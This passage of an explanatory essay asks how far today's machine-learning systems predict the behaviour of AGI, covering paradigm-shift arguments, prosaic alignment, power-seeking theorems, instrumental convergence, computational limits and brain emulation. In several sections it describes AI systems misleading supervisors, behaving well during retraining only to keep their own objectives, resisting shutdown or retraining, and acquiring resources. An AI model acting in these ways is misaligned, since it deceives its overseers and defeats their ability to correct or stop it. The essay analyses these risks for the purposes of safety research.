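Leike and his colleague answered Gauthier in much this way, arguing that a safety engineer in the age of horses could have invented brakes, seat belts and stop lights, all of which would have been useful for cars. Leike added that the engineer could have come up with roads without pedestrians by imagining extremely fast horses. Gauthier had named stop lights as a solution that belonged to the car era, but London put up a gas-lit traffic signal for horse-drawn traffic in 1868. The analogy supports either side, depending on whether we pick a problem specific to horses, such as manure, or one that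 arises whenever heavy things move quickly near people, such as collisions.

The two researchers also went through Gauthier's list and rated, quickly and by intuition, how much safety work relied on each feature and how likely it was to last. They agreed on most of them:

| Feature of current machine learning | Does safety work rely on it? | Will it hold for general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, broadly defined as acting in an environment and receiving some reward signal | Strongly | They would be very surprised if not |
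| A fixed menu of separate actions | Strongly | They did not strongly expect it to |
| Separate training and use | Useful for prototypes, but easy to generalise from | Less important |
| Gradient-based learning and a fixed set of adjustable parameters | Not for work on designing good objectives | Less important |

An audience member added the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment. According to the account, safety work relies heavily on this assumption, which is moderately likely to hold.

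These ratings came from two people who had chosen to work on machine learning, so they aren't impartial. They are still the right kind of answer, because the two considered each difference separately and judged whether it mattered. Gauthier asks the same kind of question at the end of his essay, about how closely particular risks and research directions depend on the current paradigm. He also accepts that the most philosophical safety research would still apply if the paradigm changed.

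### How much is the evidence worth?

Suppose we want to know whether AGI will have some trait, such as a tendency to mislead the people who supervise it. As an illustration, say we put the chance at 30% before looking at any system, and then observe the trait in today's models. If AGI continues the current paradigm, we now put the chance at 80% rather than 100%, because developers may remove the trait or it may fade as models improve. If AGI comes by another route, we think the observation is irrelevant and stay at 30%.

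We don't know which case we are in, so we weight each figure by its probability:

P(trait) = P(continues) × 80% + P(other route) × 30%

If there is a 70% chance that AGI continues the paradigm, this comes to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. The observation has more than doubled our estimate from 30%, even though there is a 30% chance that the paradigm will change. If the chance of continuation is only 10%, the total is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%, and the sceptical conclusion that today's systems tell us little is roughly correct.

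But it is a strong assumption that the observation has no bearing on the other route, which may partly share the trait's cause. If models mislead their supervisors because training rewards them for pleasing people who can't check everything, any system trained on human approval could learn to do the same. Suppose we raise the figure for the other route from 30% to 55%.

| Chance that AGI continues the paradigm | Other route shares none of the cause (30%) | Other route shares part of the cause (55%) |
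|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 35% | 57.5% |
| 0% | 30% | 55% |

In the bottom row, where AGI is certain to come by another route, evidence from today's models still raises the estimate from 30% to 55%. So a change of route makes the evidence useless only if the new route shares none of the trait's cause. When the current paradigm is unlikely to continue, finding out what causes a trait is more useful than refining the estimate of whether the paradigm will last. If the probability of continuation drops from 70% to 10%, a shared cause still leaves the estimate at 57.5%, much closer to 65% than to the original 30%.

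So we learn more about AGI from an experiment that explains a trait than from one that only detects it. But the explanation might not give us reason to expect the trait in AGI. If researchers found that a tendency to deceive came entirely from imitating deceptive characters in human writing, we would have no reason to raise our estimate of that tendency in a system never trained on human writing.

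The example concerns behaviour. For capability, existing systems are a better guide to the least that AGI will be able to do than to the most. If a language model proves a hard theorem, we know that a machine can do it, whatever the next machine is like. We learn much less from a failure, because another design might succeed. One obstacle that Genewein and colleagues describe is that today's systems learn mainly from concepts people have already formed, so they may be poor at forming new ones from raw data. Overcoming this may take a shift towards learning by interaction. If so, the weakness comes from the way today's systems learn, and we shouldn't expect it in every AGI.

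### Changes that nobody can foresee

The strongest recent support for the sceptical argument comes from Google DeepMind. Genewein and colleagues write that predicting true paradigm shifts and their impacts is "near impossible". They discuss several pathways from AGI to superintelligence and say that forecasters can fit a model to past trends for only one of them, the continued scaling of computation, models and data. The report is about what happens after AGI, but a paradigm shift before AGI would presumably be no easier to foresee.

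Genewein and colleagues name some candidate routes, such as artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, analogue computing, or pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. Any of these might need far less data or energy. A new architecture might also escape mathematical limits on what current networks can compute efficiently. They present all this as speculation.

They advise developing theory that doesn't depend on any one paradigm. An example is universal AI, the theory behind AIXI, which sets an upper limit on how intelligent any machine could be. Physics supplies other limits, such as the minimum energy needed to process information. Such results would hold for a language model, a brain emulation or a kind of system nobody has thought of yet.

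But we can often learn little about a particular machine from theory this general. We can use it to work out what no machine could do, but it is unlikely to help us predict how often a particular one will lie. In the standard version of universal AI, the agent can't represent itself as part of the world it reasons about, though a recent extension addresses that problem. Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that someone may build a superintelligence before the theory is complete.

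If we can't predict the effects of a paradigm shift, we can't be confident either that the next system will resemble today's models or that it won't. In the worked example, this unpredictability is a reason to be unsure whether the figure for the other route should be 30%, 55% or something else, rather than a reason to settle on 30%. Genewein and colleagues expect shifts to come mainly when improvements to the current paradigm reach a ceiling, so a long stall in progress would be some warning that a new kind of system was becoming more likely.

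Everitt, Lea and Hutter took a similar position in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), before large language models became prominent. They wrote that "we can only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" of AGI, and that its behaviour might be hard to predict even from a complete blueprint. They still thought several abstract predictions were possible, mostly about how an agent with goals would act.

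### The case for studying what we can already build

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), answered the sceptical argument in 2016 without trying to predict the route. He used the term **prosaic AGI** for AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, and claimed only that there was a reasonable chance of it, more than 10%. He thought this was enough to make aligning prosaic AGI a priority, because nobody knew how to do it and building such a system wouldn't necessarily teach us how.

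Christiano worried that developers could train a system to maximise something they can measure, such as a company's profit, but had no comparable way to train it to do what people want. A very capable system trained on profit might sell better and cheaper products, but it might also manipulate governments. This problem doesn't depend on any particular network design. Christiano thought alignment proposals were still so undeveloped that details of architecture hardly affected them, so researchers could start before they knew those details.

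He also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting. Suppose that the right approach depends completely on some unknown detail of AGI, and that the likeliest version of that detail has a probability of one in four. Researchers who bet on that version today have a one-in-four chance of doing useful work. If they wait until the answer is known, all their work will be useful. Waiting therefore makes each hour of research at most four times as productive:

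greatest gain from waiting = 1 ÷ probability of the likeliest version

But they would have much less time left. Christiano thought timing strengthened the case, because prosaic AGI was the most likely kind to arrive soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years rather than later. He also thought that any other kind of AGI would probably still use many of the same techniques.

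Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible approach. He added that if these researchers were right, it would be extremely important to establish this early, since people would have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

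Gauthier cites Christiano as an example of the assumption he is attacking. Gauthier argues that if a feature of current machine learning might disappear, safety researchers need questions and solutions that work whether or not it does. That standard seems too high. People buy insurance against fires that probably won't happen, and a solution that worked only for prosaic AGI would be very valuable if we get prosaic AGI. Elsewhere in the essay, Gauthier makes a better claim, which Christiano could accept, that bets on present-day safety work should reflect how strong we think the current paradigm is.

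### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Even if AGI is prosaic, today's safety research may not be easy to use. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo started from the conjecture that the most capable AI will need the best available algorithms, training objectives and training environments, and that a system lacking any one of these will fall far behind. Alignment schemes, however, often prescribe their own objectives and environments. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other and a human judge picks the winner.

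Kokotajlo imagined that the best way to produce general intelligence was to evolve huge neural networks in a varied collection of video games. Developers who wanted a safe debater could then train one from scratch on debates, but it would be much less capable than the systems trained on games. Or they could train a system on games first and then retrain it to debate, which would mean deliberately creating a dangerous system and then having to repair it. The system might already have its own objectives before retraining, and it might behave well during retraining only because this served them.

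The discussion that followed produced several replies:

- Language may be enough. Text contains so much of human thought that a system trained only on language might be competitive, at least at the task of helping to build the next AI.
- Predicting text might not produce an agent with its own objectives at all, in which case there would be nothing dangerous to repair. Kokotajlo accepted that his dilemma wouldn't arise if this were true, but he doubted it. Perhaps, he suggested, a network that had to predict human writing would do it by simulating a person.
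- Developers could train both abilities together. Instead of finishing an agent and then retraining it, they would improve an agent and a question-answerer side by side, so that the second always knew what the first knew.

Kokotajlo asked whether joint training would be competitive. Would AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft*, have played as well if it had also been trained to answer questions? The reply was that this was an empirical question, and that the extra burden would probably be small because the program would only have to report information it already had.

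A later update to the discussion concludes that pretrained language models have mostly turned out not to be agents with their own objectives, and that more confidence would have been justified. That is reassuring about pretraining, but it doesn't automatically extend to the final model, because the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining makes the whole process resemble Kokotajlo's second plan.

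The dilemma also complicates the sceptical argument. Kokotajlo assumed that AGI would come from current methods, and still found that a safety scheme tested on one kind of training might fail on another. His video-game agent and a language model can use the same network and learning algorithm, but they differ in what they learn from and what training rewards. So a change within the current paradigm, broadly defined, could matter more for alignment than a new architecture trained on the same data for the same objective.

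### Keeping the routes separate in a risk analysis

If the route is uncertain and affects the risk, analysts can represent each route separately instead of choosing one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) does this with a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers also use for accidents at nuclear power plants. The unwanted outcome goes at the top, with the events that could cause it below. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

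Their top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. For this to happen, a self-improving AI has to gain decisive power over humanity AND act unsafely. Lower down is the creation of the first self-improving AI, and here Barrett and Baum draw on Bostrom's chapter about paths. The routes are connected by OR:

- AI of a new design, which could be an AGI, a narrower system that specialises in AI research, neuromorphic AI, or something else.
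- Whole brain emulation, which requires scanning AND translation of the scan into a digital model AND simulation.
- Any other kind.

The separate branches help when choosing policies. Barrett and Baum consider review boards that could stop dangerous projects. They draw an arrow from the boards to each route, because a board might work well against neuromorphic AI, which could need a large dedicated project, but badly against an AI that emerged from existing networks such as the internet.

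Higher in the tree, Barrett and Baum use one set of branches for failures to contain the AI and another for failures to make its goals safe, whichever route produced the AI. A coding error or a badly chosen goal could lead to failure on any route. The diagram treats these risks as common to all routes and others as specific to one, although Barrett and Baum also mention that the unfamiliar motives of a neuromorphic AI could make safe goals harder to achieve.

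They assigned no probabilities, because they considered the values too uncertain. Anyone who adds them should be careful about where the routes rejoin. Imagine two equally likely routes. On one, containment fails with a probability of 80% and the goals are unsafe with a probability of 80%. On the other, both figures are 20%. Assuming that the two failures are independent once we know the route, the overall risk is

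0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 34%

Averaging across routes first would give 50% for each failure, and 50% × 50% is only 25%, which underestimates the risk because the same route is prone to both failures. Evidence from language models should also be weighed route by route, with full weight for AGI that continues the paradigm and less for routes that share only some of the causes.

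## What can be predicted of any AGI, whatever its route?

Some predictions about AGI are based on what it takes to pursue a goal, on mathematics, or on how computers work, rather than on evidence from language models. People who make these predictions expect them to hold however the first AGI comes about. They would be most useful if AGI were nothing like today's systems, because we would then have few other ways to predict its behavior.

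### Different goals, similar means

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may have no room for a complicated goal, or a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. But he sees no general reason why an excellent planner would have to care about anything other than the digits of pi. Even if some moral truths would motivate any fully rational being, a system could be extremely good at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them.

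The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It doesn't follow that an AGI's goals will probably be strange, or that developers could easily give it whatever goals they liked.

Even if we don't know an AGI's goals, we may be able to work out what would be useful to it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom developed the same idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, whatever else they want from life, but we wouldn't call that a drive.

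Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to their final ones. He lists five such goals, each with exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Its goal doesn't extend into the future |
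| Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals unchanged) | Its future self will go on pursuing the same goals | Others would trust it more, or offer it better deals, if it changed them |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | It has reliable advisers, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what it wants | Development would cost more than the technology is worth to it |
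| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project | Competitors already hold them, or it can't yet use them cheaply |

The exceptions can matter a great deal. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have a reason to acquire resources without limit, whichever of an extremely wide range of goals it had, because acquiring them would keep getting easier. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch could eventually secure much of the reachable universe. Even if it cared only about one planet, it could use the extra material for computers and defences. He is less sure about an agent that has to compete with others of similar power. He also warns that we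 could at most predict that an agent would seek resources, but not what it would do to get them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action that leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

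Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The player has two possible first moves:

- Left: a ghost kills Pac-Man.
- Right: Pac-Man survives and can then eat either a cherry or an apple.

Now ignore the game's usual score and assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order.

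| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six, although none of the six goals treats survival as valuable in itself. The best outcome is usually on the right simply because more of the outcomes are there. If one outcome lies to the left and *k* outcomes lie to the right, and every order is equally likely, then

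chance that going right is best = *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

With 99 outcomes on the right, the chance is 99%.

The general result rests on a symmetry. Suppose the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left, so we can pair each state on the left with a matching state on the right. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the paired states produces one that makes right better. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

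Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that leads to only one outcome has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice of two has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In this sense, Pac-Man seeks power by going right, away from the ghost. Being shut down is like being caught by the ghost, because an agent can't reach any other state afterwards. They conclude that agents that maximise their long-run average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them, if they physically could.

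The proof assumes that the agent's policy is optimal and that the agent always knows exactly which state it is in. Real agents meet neither condition, though Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to generalise. The agent also has to look ahead. In their main example, an agent that cares only about the next state has no tendency to go either way.

Another assumption is that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Developers try to choose good reward functions, so in practice harmless ones may be more common than the count suggests. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage dangerous behaviour. They also don't establish when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others.

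Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal and required only that its way of making decisions be **retargetable**. In the Pac-Man example, this means that whenever some setting of the agent leads it to choose death, we can rearrange the setting so that it chooses a fruit instead. Agents that maximise value or pick an outcome at random are retargetable, but an agent that always goes left whatever its settings is not. The more different rearrangements that work for each setting, the larger the majority of settings that favour the fruit.

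Retargetability depends partly on the route to AGI. Developers can direct reinforcement learning towards almost any reward, and simulated evolution towards almost any test of fitness. A faithful brain emulation would start with one person's motives, and its builders might have no comparable way to change them. Commercial demand is still a reason to expect retargetable systems on many routes, because customers want a general system they can direct to whatever task they have. Turner and Tadepalli caution that the reward used in training doesn't necessarily become the trained system's goal.

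### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

Gallow reaches a much weaker conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Power might likewise be useful to Sia but not worth pursuing.

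Gallow then supposes that Sia's desires are random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to fall above it as below it. Under these assumptions, given any two plans, such as seizing the electricity grid and dancing the Macarena, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

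With more than two plans available, some biases do appear:

- Sia is more likely to choose a plan with predictable results, at least if the random numbers follow a bell curve. The value of an unpredictable plan is an average over many possible outcomes, so it is less likely to be extremely high.
- Sia tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will take the first prize. Two of the three possible results require it to keep its desires. If each result is equally likely to be the best, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.
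- Sia favours choices that leave it with more choices later, for much the same reason that Pac-Man goes right.

The last of these agrees with the theorem. The disagreement is about whether having more choices amounts to survival or power in any ordinary sense. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If Sia plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so a randomly motivated Sia will often prefer it to certain survival. Killing all humans might also leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, because other people force decisions on us.

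Gallow also points out that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. He concludes that Sia has no better than even odds of pursuing most of the items on Bostrom's list, though preserving desires is the most plausible exception. In his view, the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

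Readers of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, challenged the comparison of whole plans. One imagined an agent that can either make a million small changes to the world or spend its first step improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. In any pair of complete plans, each may be equally likely to be the better one, yet nearly all the best plans might start with better technology. We want to predict the first step. Gallow answered that power-seeking plans may be more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

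The commenter then changed the example so that everything was predictable and better technology did not add to the number of available actions. This version shows that the dispute depends on how Sia's desires for different outcomes are related. If they are completely independent, improving technology has no advantage, because equally many plans start with each action and each plan is equally likely to be the best. If Sia values similar outcomes similarly, improving technology does have an advantage, because more powerful tools let Sia get closer to whatever kind of outcome it likes most.

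Some commenters thought this was more realistic, and it does seem to be, since an agent that wants paperclips will value a million of them about as much as a million and one. But one of the commenters rejected the idea of a randomly selected goal as arbitrary, and argued that we should ask which goals actual training produces. That would make the prediction depend on the route again.

### Enough resources, or as many as possible?

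Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different problem, about what it means for an action to promote a goal. If it means making the goal more likely, we have to specify what we are comparing the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing doesn't always work. Suppose a job applicant will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by making any enquiry. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

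This weakens the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The claim is plausible if the alternative is to acquire nothing, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. When the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, the claim would be alarming if true, but it is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, and argues that this account doesn't support the alarming conclusion either.

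Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using more resources to recount them, because each recount makes success very slightly more certain. This applies only if the agent is trying to maximize the probability of success and has no better use for its effort. The person who buys gum doesn't keep checking, because it isn't worth the trouble. Sharadin thinks that dangerous instrumental reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak. But even a weak reason can be enough if the agent has no reason to stop.

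David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised both the mathematics and the wider argument. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. The Pac-Man example illustrates only a weaker version, because Pac-Man keeps options open by going right but doesn't take them away from anyone else.

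Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may not help us much with prediction, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A scientist and a politician might disagree about whether a laboratory or a seat in parliament would give them more power. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because an agent that controls everything can do whatever its goals require.

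### An AGI of unknown origin

Suppose an AGI appears and we know nothing about how it was made. Bostrom and Turner would expect it to avoid shutdown if it plans well and cares about the distant future, whatever kind of machine it is. Gallow would say that if we know nothing about its desires, we should be close to undecided about most of Bostrom's list. Sharadin would want to know whether its goals require extreme resources or only moderate ones.

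These positions are closer than they look, because they all make the prediction depend on how far into the future the agent's goals extend, whether it can ever do enough to satisfy them, and what it would have to give up to get more. These features depend on what training rewards, which is part of the route, but not directly on whether the system is a transformer. A system that learned to answer a question and stop could behave very differently from one that learned to increase a company's profits over several years, even if both used the same network.

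Any AGI that competently pursues an open-ended goal over a long period will usually have some reason to keep operating, keep its goals and gather useful resources. We can't tell how strong that reason will be, or whether other things the AGI cares about will outweigh it, without learning more about its goals.

### Limits that apply to every system

We can say more about what no AGI will be able to do. AIXI, the idealised agent that Bostrom used as an example of a dangerous design, is also the standard of comparison in a general theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe how it works:

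1. AIXI starts with every world that a computer program could simulate, and treats each as a hypothesis about the world it is in. Simpler worlds, which need shorter programs, get more weight.
2. As observations arrive, it updates the weights by the rules of probability.
3. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the worlds according to their weights.

AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful later, and otherwise uses what it already knows. The same weighting gives a measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

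score = sum over all computable tasks of 2^(−length of the task's shortest program) × expected reward on the task

A task whose shortest program is 20 bits long therefore counts about a thousandth as much as one whose program is 10 bits long. No agent can beat AIXI by this measure. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable worlds, so it sets a limit on how quickly any system can learn from data.

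But this limit applies to average performance across all possible worlds, so a specialised program can beat AIXI at a particular task. A human brain doesn't need to do well in every world, because evolution has adapted it to one. Real programs can only approximate AIXI. More computation improves the approximation, but simple versions need rapidly growing amounts for each small gain.

Genewein and colleagues argue that the current paradigm might go very far, though they do not regard their argument as proof that it will. Training a huge network to predict varied data can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's method of prediction, and engineers could then add planning.

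Logic and the theory of computation set further limits. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem, and faster computers don't help with it. A program can solve other problems in principle, but the time needed rises steeply as the problem grows. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of *n* on-off switches, there are 2^*n* combinations to try, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

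A cleverer method may avoid the search altogether, and it is often hard to prove that none exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, held that any method for solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that an AI system from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Nobody yet knows whether every problem whose answers are easy to check can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question. Many of the known limits apply only to the hardest cases or to perfect answers. A delivery company, for example, can save a lot of fuel with a good route that isn't the shortest possible one.

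An AGI is also subject to physical limits. It can't send information faster than light, measure anything with perfect precision, or speed up an experiment that it can't simulate. If a drug takes five years to show its effects and no simulation is accurate enough to replace the trial, even a superintelligence has to wait five years for the results.

These limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine, but Genewein and colleagues say we can't easily use them to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

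### What any digital mind could do

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that an AGI running on digital computers would have over people. Some would come simply from its being software, while others would depend on how it thinks and learns.

| Advantage | What digital hardware provides | What depends on the design or learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact duplicates of the program and its memories | Very little |
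| Pausing, backup and moving to another computer | A complete saved state that can resume later | Very little |
| Speed | Faster processing, and faster input and output | Whether the system can use parallel processors, and whether more thinking improves its answers |
| Memory | Far more storage than a brain has | Whether the system can find and use what it stores |
| Sharing what it has learned | Exact records of what each copy saw and did | Whether other copies can learn from the records or merge what they have learned |

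We can predict with the most confidence that a digital AGI can be copied. Whether it is a language model or an emulated person, if it can do a job, its owners can run a second copy without repeating the training. The number of copies depends on the available computers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

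Memory depends more on the design. Today's language models have memorised large parts of the internet because of how they learn as well as the size of their computers. An emulation could search the same text quickly but might, like the person it copied, be able to keep only a few things in mind at once. Greater capacity could even be a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep concepts partly because they can take in and communicate so little. A machine without those limits may not need such concepts, and so may not develop them.

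How well copies of an AGI can share what they learn depends most on the learning method. Nearly identical copies of a neural network can average the changes training makes to their weights, so each benefits from the experience of all. Two emulated people who had spent a year in different jobs would have no obvious way to do this. They could exchange recordings, but watching someone else act doesn't always teach an agent what would happen if it acted itself. Today's language models are in between. Their copies can pass notes to one another, but they can't merge what they have learned until developers train them again.

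An AGI might also run on analogue hardware. If its abilities depended on the physical quirks of one device, nobody could simply copy it to another. So even the advantages that look most universal depend on the route.

Bostrom points out that an agent that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any one copy. It has more reason to make sure that the surviving copies keep its goals. Such an agent might not resist if developers planned to shut down one copy, but it might resist if they planned to retrain every copy.

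## How would an AGI copied from the brain, or modelled on it, behave?

Developers could make an AGI that resembles the human brain either by copying a particular person's brain in software or by building a new mind that learns the way brains do. The copy would start with that person's motives, while the new mind would start with whatever motives its developers gave it.

### Copying a brain

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that divides whole brain emulation into three steps: scanning a preserved brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating that model with a real or virtual body so it can sense and act.

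Scans alone probably aren't enough. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers also need recordings from living brains to work out how the neurons behave and to check the finished model.

Following the roadmap, they also distinguish an emulation from a simulation in a narrower sense. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation does so through the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. Max Schons, who led the project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*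 that "in a sense, large language models are brain simulators".

The distinction matters for prediction because a model that only matches outputs can go wrong in unfamiliar situations, which an AGI would often face.

### What we could predict from the person

We could judge how a faithful emulation would behave from ordinary evidence about the person's character, such as how they treated subordinates, whether they kept promises when doing so was against their interests, and what they did with power when they had some. Other routes don't provide decades of observations of a mind before it exists. Developers could also choose whom to copy.

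This evidence would be most useful on an emulation's first day. Even then, the first emulations might each be a "distorted human-ish mind", as Bostrom put it in The Conversation. The distortion might be uneven, so an emulation could be as good at mathematics as the original but have much less patience. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could compare the two side by side.

Speed would cause trouble even if the copy were perfect. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulation would live through about 82 years in a month, and would wait nearly 17 hours for someone to finish a one-minute answer. We know very little about how that would affect anyone.

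A million copies of one honest person would share that person's blind spots, so they would be worse at catching each other's mistakes than a million different honest people. Their owners could also edit them by adding neurons, removing memories or restoring an earlier version whenever a copy refused to work. After enough editing, the original person's history might be of little use in predicting how the copies would behave.

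### A fly brain in software

The fruit fly shows how much a wiring diagram can predict. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of an adult fly's brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used the same simple rules for every neuron. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and it fires if the voltage reaches −45. When it fires, it gives each neuron that it connects to a push:

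push = number of synapses between them × 0.275 millivolts

The push is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. The receiving neuron adds up its pushes, which fade over about 5 milliseconds, and its voltage changes as follows:

rate of change = (total push − height above resting voltage) ÷ 20 milliseconds

The value 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. The other values came from earlier research, the map, and software that predicts which chemical signal each neuron uses. Shiu and colleagues did not train the model on any behaviour.

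When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of a hundred, so the result depended on the real wiring.

The model also correctly predicted that one poorly understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding. Earlier work had suggested instead that these neurons attracted flies to slightly salty food. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate them in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water. They still responded to a strong sugar solution, as the model had predicted.

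Of the 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because one set of tests contained mostly easy cases. In that set, researchers activated 106 types of neuron in real flies, and only 14 made the flies extend the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of the 106, but always guessing "no response" would have been right about 92. Without this set, the model's accuracy was 84%. Still, the model found 10 of the 14 types that did cause a response and raised only one false alarm, whereas always guessing "no response" would have found none.

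Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from what it leaves out. Neurons in the model stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a living fly, inhibiting a neuron that was holding back a response may release that response, and the model seems to have missed at least one case of this. It also failed on a neuron type that appears to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from the synapse. The model has no neuropeptides, no direct electrical junctions between cells, and no internal states such as hunger. Its connections never change, so it can't learn.

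For our purposes, the model's lack of internal states such as hunger may matter more than the 91%. In a real fly, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons. The model would be the same whether the fly that supplied the map had been starving or had just eaten, so it can predict which neurons respond to sugar but not how much a fly wants it.

### The difficulty with larger brains

Research on other animals has similar gaps. Zanichelli and colleagues rated landmark simulations on ten features. A summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), describes them as strong on connections but limited in their checks against behaviour. Some features were missing from all the simulations.

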